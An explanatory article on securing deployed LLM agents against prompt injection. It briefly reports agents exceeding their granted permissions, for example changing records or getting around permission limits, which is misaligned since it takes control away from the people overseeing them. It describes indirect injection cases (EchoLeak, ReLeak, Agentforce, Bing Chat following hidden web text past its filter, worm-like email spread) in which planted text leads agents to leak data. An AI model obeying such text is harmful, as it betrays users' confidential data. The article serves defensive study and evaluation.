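# Securing Deployed LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection and Newer Threats

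## What an agent is, and why text it reads can redirect it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. This setup lets the agent take several steps towards a goal and change things outside the chat. Companies use agents for tasks such as answering customers and writing code. During these tasks, agents read a lot of text that neither the company nor the user wrote, and an attacker who can place a few sentences in that text can sometimes make the agent do what the attacker wants. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

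The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, has published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications and a standard for controlling agents. Prompt injection heads the list for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of losses. Their worry has a technical basis in how an agent works.

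### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the same cycle, in which a program prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function that the output selects) and puts the result into the next prompt.

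An online shop, for example, might have a support assistant with three tools, which open customers' tickets, look up orders and send email from the shop's address. A member of the support staff asks it to deal with the newest ticket. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the employee's request. The model outputs text that names the ticket tool. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness detects the call, runs the function and adds the customer's words to the end of the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt and outputs a call to the order tool with the order number from the ticket. The harness adds the order record to the prompt. On the next pass the model drafts a reply and calls the mail tool, and on the last it outputs a closing message with no tool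 call, which ends the loop.

On each pass, the model works from everything that came before. Willison describes these earlier steps as the agent's short-term memory, and an agent could hardly finish a task without them. The customer's words are therefore still in the prompt when the model decides whom to email and what to write.

OpenAI's (2025) guide to the prompt format of its gpt-oss models illustrates such a prompt with an example in which a user asks about the weather. By the time the model answers, its input contains a general system message, the developer's instructions and tool descriptions, the user's question, the model's own reasoning that it needs the weather function, the call to that function and the result. The harness turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. Special tokens mark where each message begins and which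 role it belongs to. If instructions from different roles conflict, the guide ranks the system first, followed by the developer, the user, the assistant's own output and finally tool results.

### One stream of text

Under that ranking, a customer's ticket has less authority than anything else in the prompt because it arrives as a tool result. But the model has learned to apply the ranking, and no separate mechanism checks that it does. OpenAI's guide describes a similar limit for output formats. Describing a format in the prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee the format, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce a grammar while the model generates its answer. Developers have no such grammar for enforcing authority among roles.

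In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. NIST says that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

The role markers could still work as a boundary in practice if models tracked them well. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether they do in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of each role and trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations, to tell which role a token belonged to. Since the wording never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. In a conversation in one of the gpt-oss models,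 passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's. In a test closer to the ticket queue, text that sounded like a user but sat inside a tool result scored 88% as user and 9% as tool in one model.

The scores also correlated with behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% in the group with the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary does not exist in the model's internal representations. That is a large claim to base on linear probes in several models, and the markers may well have some effect that such probes miss. The narrower finding, that how a piece of text sounds can outweigh the label the harness puts on it, is enough to matter to a company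 running an agent.

So an injected ticket could make the support assistant look up other customers' orders and email their names and addresses to the attacker.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

NIST sorts these attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who gives the model instructions that work against the higher-trust ones from the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never use the system directly but controls something it will read, and the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview, which the model treats as coming from the recruiter.

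A jailbreak differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the terms, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own rules, such as a rule against helping with crimes. Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from somebody else.

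Sources do not use these terms consistently. NIST counts jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack and notes that a third party can use jailbreak techniques inside an indirect injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) does not separate direct from indirect injection. The differences still have practical consequences for the shop. An employee who coaxes the assistant into writing something obscene has jailbroken it, and the harm is probably limited to the text. If the shop also puts the assistant in a chat window on its website, a customer who persuades it to ignore the refund policy has carried out a direct injection. If the same customer puts the same words in a ticket, the injection is indirect. The employee who opens the queue doesn't know about it, and the words reach an assistant working with staff access.

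### From a translation prompt to Bing Chat

The name "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Goodside's prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an order to drop the task and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even after Goodside added a long warning to the prompt that the passage might contain such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole because developers were already building paid software that added users' text to prompts in the same way. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. On 16 September Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*,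 admitted having no reliable answer.

In those cases the attacker was the person typing, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection, in which someone other than the user writes the injected prompt, and was the first study of it in real applications. The researchers targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They also built test applications, mainly on GPT-4, with tools for web search, email, an address book and stored notes. These tools returned prepared content so that no attack could reach a real system.

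The email application is most like the shop's assistant. An incoming message led the model to consult the address book and forward the attack to other people, whose assistants might then process it and spread it further, like a computer worm. In the application with stored notes, the model saved part of the attack, and when it retrieved the notes after a reset, the attacker regained control of it. Bing Chat followed instructions that were on a web page but invisible to human visitors. In one session, it tried over several turns to get the user's name and then steered the user towards a link. Prompts that Bing Chat's filter normally blocked when a user typed them got through when they were on a web page. The attack on Copilot was less reliable, and it was much less effective inside larger programs.

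Greshake and colleagues also mapped the possible harms, including data theft, fraud, skewed summaries and loss of service. They demonstrated attacks but reported no success rates, and the models they tested are now more than three years old, so their results don't show how often such attacks work today. They did show that an outsider with no account or access could reach a company's tools by writing something that the company's model would later read.

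### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. A careless program builds a database query by pasting a visitor's form input between two fragments of SQL, the query language, so a visitor who types SQL into a name field can run commands on the database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never treats that text as a command.

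Willison at first hoped prompts could work the same way, with one field for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such fields and that injections through the data field still worked. In April 2023 Willison added to the post that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language models.

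This is why David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Both attacks cause data to be treated as instructions, but the comparison misleads engineers about the remedy. A database engine handles commands and values differently, while a language model handles only tokens, so an engineer who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may never get one. David C prefers the older idea of the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its privileges on their behalf.

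The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. The compiler drew authority from both the company and the user and, in Hardy's words, had "no way to keep them apart", though no single line of its code was wrong.

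The support assistant is in the same position, because its mail access comes from the shop and the wording comes from whoever wrote the ticket. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not give the compiler one. This works because the compiler's programmers know on whose behalf it is writing at each point in the code. When a language model outputs a call to the mail tool, nobody can reliably tell whether the developer's instructions or the ticket produced it. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

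### Describing and measuring the exposure

A designer who takes that advice needs a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it, how an attack could arrive, and what the design assumes is safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications in this way. For an assistant that searches and moves files on a computer, they start by assuming that the attacker controls the contents and names of some files. The shop needs to protect its customer records and the use of its email address, and the attacker could be anyone who can open a ticket. The design can't assume the order database is safe, because customers type their own delivery notes.

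The security architecture is the arrangement of models, tools, permissions and checks that determines what an attack can achieve. For example, two shops could run the same model, but one has a mail tool that accepts any address, while the other uses ordinary code to restrict the tool to the customer who opened the ticket. In the second shop, an injected ticket that fools the model still cannot send one customer's data to an address the attacker chooses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their work on the possibility that a system can stay secure even though its model remains vulnerable.

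To compare architectures, researchers measure how often attacks succeed and how much useful work survives. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, set out definitions for both. AgentDojo is a simulated workplace with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger, across four settings. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives the security cases:

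(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

Utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effect the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts to determine each outcome, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as a judge.

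AgentDojo also allows a stricter count, in which a case is lost if any one of several attacks succeeds. This better represents an attacker who can keep sending tickets. If each ticket independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, but the success rate per target can still be very different from the rate per attempt.

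A low attack success rate also means little without the utility figure beside it. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A defence can also look effective while making the agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that generates new attacks, includes a test of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter called PIGuard. A fixed attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases without the filter and in none with it, but utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of about four in ten of the tasks the agent had completed before. The benchmark's own attacks still got through the filter in 8.2% of cases.

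## What surveys show about agents in use

AgentDojo and AutoDojo measure attacks on agents in simulated workplaces. A company's own risk also depends on what its agents can read, what they can change and how long they run before someone checks on them. Companies seldom publish these details, so academic researchers have questioned the engineers who build agents and searched vendors' public documents, while security companies have paid for polls on how often agents cause trouble. The engineers' answers are better evidence of how exposed agents are than the polls, though the polls produce the most striking numbers.

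### How engineers build agents for real use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all collected between April and November 2025. The main survey results come from the 86 responses that explicitly concerned a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question about their system or stop after the first part of the questionnaire, so the number of answers behind each percentage varies and is often far below 86. The question about steps received 60 answers, the one about users 67 and the one about data 29.

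Of the 60 systems, 68% (about 41) run for at most ten steps before they need input from a user, and 47% (about 28) run for at most four. A low limit reduces how much a hijacked agent can do before it needs input, but the attack on the online shop's support assistant fits within ten steps because it needs only three tool calls: opening a ticket, looking up an order and sending an email. The question covered any kind of user input, so an assistant that finishes a job and waits for the next request counts even if nobody checks what it did.

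Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It handles each task on its own, but the overall objectives stay fixed. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps mistakes from affecting live systems. How much protection a workflow gives depends on how it is enforced. According to Pan and colleagues, teams limit their agents' behaviour both through prompts and by giving them few tools. Injected text can override a prompt but cannot give the agent a new tool. The count of 16 includes workflows that rely on either kind of limit.

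Employees of the organisation are the main users of 52% of the 67 systems, and outside customers are the main users of 40%. Several teams told the researchers that they start with internal users because mistakes do less harm there and colleagues can step in. This is sensible for managing errors, but it offers less protection against indirect injection. The shop's assistant, for example, has only employees as users, but its attacker is a customer who writes a ticket. The questionnaire had no item on whether outsiders can write what an agent reads. In the interviews, by contrast with the survey, 15 of the 20 systems serve users at other companies and only five serve the builder's own staff.

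Twenty of 29 respondents (69%) ticked an option that covered "non-public, confidential, or otherwise federated data". This figure needs the most care because the option could include an agent that searches an ordinary staff handbook, and because the sample was small. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 83%. It is still reasonable to conclude that access to private data is common among production agents. In the same question, 26 respondents said their agents take in information from other systems such as databases, and ten said theirs retrieve public material from sources such as the web.

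The interviewed teams said that they currently put the quality and correctness of output ahead of security. Most of the protection they described came from restrictions on what the agent can do:

- Six teams allow only read access. One agent that investigates outages writes bug reports and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out.
- Three teams run the agent in a sandbox or simulation, and one of these merges the agent's code only after software has checked it.
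- One team has put its own layer of functions between the agent and the production tools.
- One team gives the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but finds that the agent can get round them when tools or documents have conflicting permissions.

These measures are stronger than a warning in a prompt because software outside the model enforces most of them. But teams often adopted them to make agents reliable, and a restriction that prevents accidents may not stop an attacker. For example, an agent with read-only access cannot corrupt a database, but it may still put confidential records into an answer that goes to the wrong person.

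The survey cannot confirm that builders rank security low, because respondents could not rank it by itself. The questionnaire grouped security with testing and the integration of old systems, and privacy with user trust and regulation. Eleven of 29 respondents put "core technical performance" first, which Pan and colleagues treat as evidence that reliability is the main difficulty. But the questionnaire asked which categories mattered most for continuing development, not which were hardest. The claim that security comes second therefore depends on the interviews.

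The finding that 74% of 31 systems rely on people to evaluate their output has the same problem. That category combines expert review and citation checks with red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, so the total doesn't show how many teams had tried an attack. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected results, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. A team without a benchmark is unlikely to have measured its agent's utility, so it would struggle to tell how much a new defence reduces that utility.

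Some teams also keep old models running because they had fitted their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model broke the workflow. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent in service has whatever resistance to injection its supplier has trained into newer models.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They describe the result as a record of leading practice, so companies with less experience may well set looser limits. A year has also passed since the last interview. A somewhat later poll also suggests that most organisations keep people involved. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 13% reported fully autonomous agents, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but have people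 review riskier ones, and 24% keep a person involved in most tasks. When an agent exceeds its scope, however, only 11% block it automatically, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% log the action.

### What vendors disclose about their products

Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues studied had built their agent software in-house. Many other companies buy a finished product or assemble an agent on a vendor's platform. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 such products: 12 chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 platforms for business workflows. They chose widely used or commercially important products that work for general tasks without programming, which excludes internal systems and specialised agents. For each product, they filled in 45 fields from public information available by 31 December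 2025. They sometimes opened accounts to look at the interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved.

Eight of the fields concern safety, ranging from guardrails and sandboxing to outside testing and known incidents. Across the 30 products, that makes 240 entries, and the researchers found no information for 135 of them, or 56%. Business platforms had the largest share of empty entries, with 69 of 104, compared with 24 of 40 for browser agents and 42 of 96 for chat applications. An empty entry under known incidents, however, may only mean that nobody has reported one.

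Sandboxing is documented for nine of the 30 products, and defences against prompt injection for seven. Some of the others may also have these protections, because Staufer and colleagues used "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. A vendor may choose not to disclose a protection, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only 23% had responded in any form by publication, and the companies behind four of the products sent substantive comments.

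Documentation is also weak evidence that a protection works. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but in 2025 security researchers found several injection vulnerabilities in Comet, its browser with a built-in agent. One of them let a malicious web page give the agent commands. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, reports that an outside firm penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but it has published neither the method nor the results. Of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, only four have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. For most of the others, a buyer has to ask the vendor or run its own tests.

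The index also shows that agents don't always work in short runs under close supervision. On six of the business platforms, a finished agent can start when an email arrives or a database entry changes, then work without human involvement. If the shop moved its assistant to such a platform and had it start on every new ticket, a customer could write a ticket that both starts the agent and redirects it. Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources, so the products' customers can add more routes for data to enter and leave. Four products that run autonomously had no documented way to stop an agent.

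Several vendors leave the main security choices to the customer. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but document no sandboxing or other containment. Two companies could therefore buy the same product and have very different exposure, which an index of products cannot show. Vendors may also have changed their products and documentation in the eleven months since the cut-off.

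### Polls of incidents

Neither study measures how often deployed agents come to harm. Industry polls are an attempt to do so. Five with results from 2026, none of them produced by a statistical office or regulator, put the share of organisations with some kind of incident at 47% to 88%.

The Cloud Security Alliance polled 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). In its January 2026 poll of 418 people, the figure was 65%. A real increase might explain part of the difference, but the wording also changed from a "security incident" to "AI agent-related incidents", which could include an agent that simply broke something. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*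 presented the 65% as cybersecurity incidents.

Two other polls reported figures of about 88%. Gravitee, which sells software for managing data connections and agents, said in a release on CIO Dive (2026) that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to an agent. The news site Claw Times gives the sample as 919. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* reports a survey of 750 people responsible for data, security or AI programmes, about a third each from finance, healthcare and government. AvePoint, a data-governance company, commissioned the study and Osterman Research ran it, according to Osterman Research's page *The State of AI 2026* (2026). Another Osterman Research page gives the share with at least one agent-related security incident as 88.4%. AvePoint's web article *The State of AI in 2026* describes the same 88.4% as the share with a "security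 breach", a term that normally means someone gained unauthorised access.

*The agent security gap*, from the technology news outlet VentureBeat, gives the clearest breakdown. It reports a June 2026 survey of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees each. Of these, 54% had experienced an incident or a near-miss. Only 18% had a confirmed incident, while the other 36% had a near-miss, catching the problem before it did harm.

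| Poll | Who was behind it | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity | Zenity sells agent security | 445, September and November 2025 | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| VentureBeat | News outlet's own research series | 107, June 2026 | Confirmed incident or near-miss | 54% (18% confirmed) |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Token Security | Token Security sells identity controls for agents | 418, January 2026 | Agent-related incident | 65% |
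| Gravitee, on CIO Dive | Gravitee sells agent management | 919 | Experienced or suspected security or privacy incident | 88% |
| AvePoint | AvePoint sells data governance | 750, published June 2026 | Agent-related security incident | 88.4% |

Counting near-misses triples the rate in VentureBeat's poll from 18% to 54%. Gravitee's headline figure combines suspected cases with experienced ones, which could have a similar effect. Without separate counts, nobody can convert one poll's result into the terms of another.

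### What respondents count, and what they can know

Most of the polls cover far more than attacks. In their poll, the Alliance and Zenity also asked whether agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity (2026) gives the examples of a procurement agent that should only research suppliers but requests a quote, and a support agent that should only retrieve information but changes records. Gravitee's examples include agents that acted on outdated information. Such mistakes can be harmful, but they can happen without an attacker, and a defence against prompt injection would not necessarily prevent them.

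AvePoint's article comes closest to giving a figure for prompt injection. It lists "manipulation by malicious or untrusted inputs" at 49.6%, just behind data leakage at 50.1%. This is hard to reconcile with OWASP's ranking, which found that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection. Companies may leave most attacks unreported, or respondents may have counted attempts that failed. Some may also have chosen the option because a faulty document from outside had confused an agent. The percentage is too ambiguous to use as an estimate of successful attacks.

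Many respondents would also struggle to count incidents. Another Cloud Security Alliance poll, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 68% of respondents could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In the January poll, 68% claimed strong visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Such organisations may miss incidents or blame an agent for something an employee did. An organisation that monitors its agents closely may also report more near-misses than a careless one.

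Two surveys by Okta, which sells identity software, show how much executives' confidence depends on what they are asked. *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they had authority to do. In *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 90% of executives were confident of their organisation's visibility into AI tools, although 52% of employees admitted to using such tools without approval. The two results may be compatible, because knowing broadly which AI tools a company uses is much easier than knowing every agent's permissions, and the second survey included executives in charge of data and engineering as well as security.

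All five polls report the share of organisations with at least one event, and this share rises with the number of agents an organisation runs. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of an incident in a year, a company with one agent would have a 2% chance of at least one incident, while a company with 50 agents would have a chance of about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). VentureBeat's results fit this pattern: 49% of companies with up to 1,000 employees reported an incident or near-miss, against 63% of larger ones, though larger companies differ in other ways too. Correcting for the number of agents would require reliable counts, which are lacking. In a poll with the identity company Strata, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between one and 100 agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance noted that the answers reflected confusion over what an autonomous agent is.

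### Sponsors and headlines

VentureBeat acknowledges that its respondents chose to take part and were not randomly sampled. People who have had trouble with agents, or whose job is to secure them, have more reason than others to answer such a survey. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, so AvePoint's 750 respondents are not necessarily better evidence than VentureBeat's 107.

The companies behind the other four polls have products that are easier to sell when incident rates are high. Zenity and Token Security each paid for their poll and helped the Cloud Security Alliance write the questions, although the Alliance's staff analysed the answers. This gives the sponsor influence over what counts as an incident and which result goes into the headline, though it doesn't make the responses false. Some of the published claims go further than the data or are easy to misread.

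The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), based on a poll with Zenity, found that 53% of organisations have agents that exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", while 8% said this never happens. Zenity's chief executive described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That is true only if violations are routine in every organisation that did not answer "never", including the 53%.

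In the January poll, 65% of organisations had an agent-related incident. Of those, 61% had data exposed, according to The Paypers, a trade publication, which works out to about 40% of all respondents (0.65 × 0.61). The release on the poll gives the 61% without stating the base, so a reader could take it for a share of all respondents.

AvePoint describes a "paradox" in which confident organisations still suffer incidents, and suggests that confidence may itself be a sign of risk. Among respondents who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, 72% had had an incident of AI-related unauthorised access, compared with 62% of those who were "extremely confident". The more confident group did somewhat better, the opposite of what AvePoint's suggestion would predict. AvePoint's argument also omits the most important comparison, with organisations that lack confidence.

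Articles and sales material often place these five figures beside others that measure different things. The consultancy Kroll reports that 76% of businesses had a security incident over two years, counting incidents that involved any AI application or model. Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, reports that 97% of enterprise leaders expect a serious incident involving an autonomous system within a year. Two of the reports are also easy to confuse, because the security company NeuralTrust gave its own report the same title as Gravitee's, *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*. A question on adoption in NeuralTrust's report drew 164 answers.

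### What a subgroup of 22 can show

Some polls go beyond incident rates and link them to particular security practices. VentureBeat asked how companies manage credentials, the keys and passwords with which agents log in to other systems. At 74 of the 107 companies, at least some agents shared credentials, and 47 of these companies had had an incident or near-miss. At 22 companies every agent had its own identity with limited permissions, and nine of these had been affected. The difference looks large:

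47/74 − 9/22 ≈ 63.5% − 40.9% = 22.6 percentage points

But each company in the smaller group accounts for 4.5 percentage points. If three more of the 22 had been affected, the gap would have shrunk to about nine points. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.635 × 0.365 / 74 + 0.409 × 0.591 / 22) ≈ 0.119

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 22.6 ± 1.96 × 11.9 points, or from about −1 to 46. The data are compatible with either no benefit or a very large benefit from separate credentials. The formula also assumes random samples, so the true uncertainty is greater.

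VentureBeat notes that the group is small and that the result is an association, but also writes that the gap "suggests significance". The gap falls just short of significance at the conventional 5% level. Even a statistically significant gap would have several possible explanations. A company with three agents can easily give each one its own identity, and it also has fewer that could fail. Companies that manage credentials carefully probably take other precautions too. The total also includes near-misses, so it depends partly on how well each company monitors its agents.

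Separate credentials may still be a good idea. When agents share a key, one hijacked agent can use all of the key's permissions, and investigators may be unable to tell which agent acted. These risks follow from how credentials work, and a comparison that depends on a subgroup of 22 companies cannot confirm them or rule them out.

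## The assumptions built into older agents

The best guide to an agent's risk that a company has is often the agent's design, especially what its builders assumed about attackers. Polls of incidents don't measure the risk of an individual agent. The builders' assumptions matter most in older agents, meaning those still in use but designed before the research of 2025. That year, researchers broke many common protections by adapting their attacks to each one. They also published architectures that use ordinary software outside the model to limit what an agent can do.

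### Exposed, vulnerable and breached

An agent is exposed if outsiders can get text into its prompt, if it holds private data or can act, and if it relies for protection on something known to be unreliable. It is vulnerable if someone knows of an attack that works on it, and breached if someone has used such an attack to do harm. The online shop's support assistant, for example, would be exposed from its first day. It would count as vulnerable once a tester wrote a ticket that made it leak a record, and as breached once a criminal obtained a real customer's details.

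Each claim needs different evidence. A description of the design is enough to establish exposure, while a claim of vulnerability requires a working attack, and a claim of breach requires logs or a victim. The argument that an older agent is exposed has three premises:

1. The agent reads text that outsiders can write.
2. It holds private data or can take actions that matter.
3. Its protection depends on an assumption that has since failed in practice.

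If all three premises are true, the agent is exposed by definition. A company can check the first two against a list of the agent's data sources and tools. The premise about assumptions takes more judgement, because a safeguard that failed in one product may hold in another. For that reason, an exposed agent is not necessarily vulnerable. Exposure is still worth correcting before anyone finds a working attack, and criminals are now looking for one. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they are developing tools for use against AI agents.

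### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that became known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public sources. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material and follow the instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send confidential data to the attacker.

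Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. However, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began only when the employee asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned. An attacker could choose a subject that employees often ask about, such as leave.

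Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page on the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations as at risk. It shows two severity scores, 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. The lower score is for an attack that is simple to carry out over a network, requires no account and no action by the victim, and causes a high loss of confidentiality but does not affect the integrity or availability of data.

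Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no attacker had reached users' data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported. Copilot was therefore vulnerable for at least four months, but no one has reported a breach through EchoLeak.

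The only known EchoLeak attack was Aim Labs' own demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral overstate when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described the method as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs presented it as new because the victim did not have to click.

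Microsoft's repair seems to have dealt mainly with how data got out. Reddy and Gujral report that the company began stripping certain links and images from incoming outside content and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's external communications. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed more than a dozen similar flaws in products from ChatGPT to Slack and found that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Such a repair removes a vulnerability, but the assistant is still exposed if it continues to read strangers' email alongside private files.

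Copilot's later history supports this distinction. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described another flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, described three more zero-click attacks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks could send data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had patched all three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real-world attacks.

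*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since they exposed a similar flaw. Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from that conclusion. The flaws are not in doubt, because Microsoft patched them.

### Five assumptions that failed

**The attacker is the user.** A designer who assumes this will concentrate protection on the login page and the chat box. Willison attributes part of the problem to developers confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. Those who think the worst outcome is a user coaxing out an embarrassing answer often decide that the issue doesn't concern them. In EchoLeak, the login allowed only employees with accounts to question Copilot, but an attacker without an account could still get text to Copilot by emailing an employee.

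**Company documents and mail are safe to read.** Text in a company's systems may still come from a stranger. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports a case very similar to that of the support assistant. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a public web form for sales enquiries, which saves what visitors type as records in the company's database. Researchers at Zenity found that instructions hidden in such a record could take control of an agent that later processed it. The agent would then look up other customers' accounts and leak details such as company names and deal sizes.

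Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, again by blocking the route by which data could leave. The form let outsiders write to the customer database, just as the shop's ticket page lets customers write to the ticket queue. Because outsiders could not log in to the database, an agent's designers might reasonably have trusted it. Conventional mail security is also a poor substitute for knowing who wrote a text. Reddy and Gujral assume that spam filters would let the EchoLeak email through, because it contained text but no malicious attachment.

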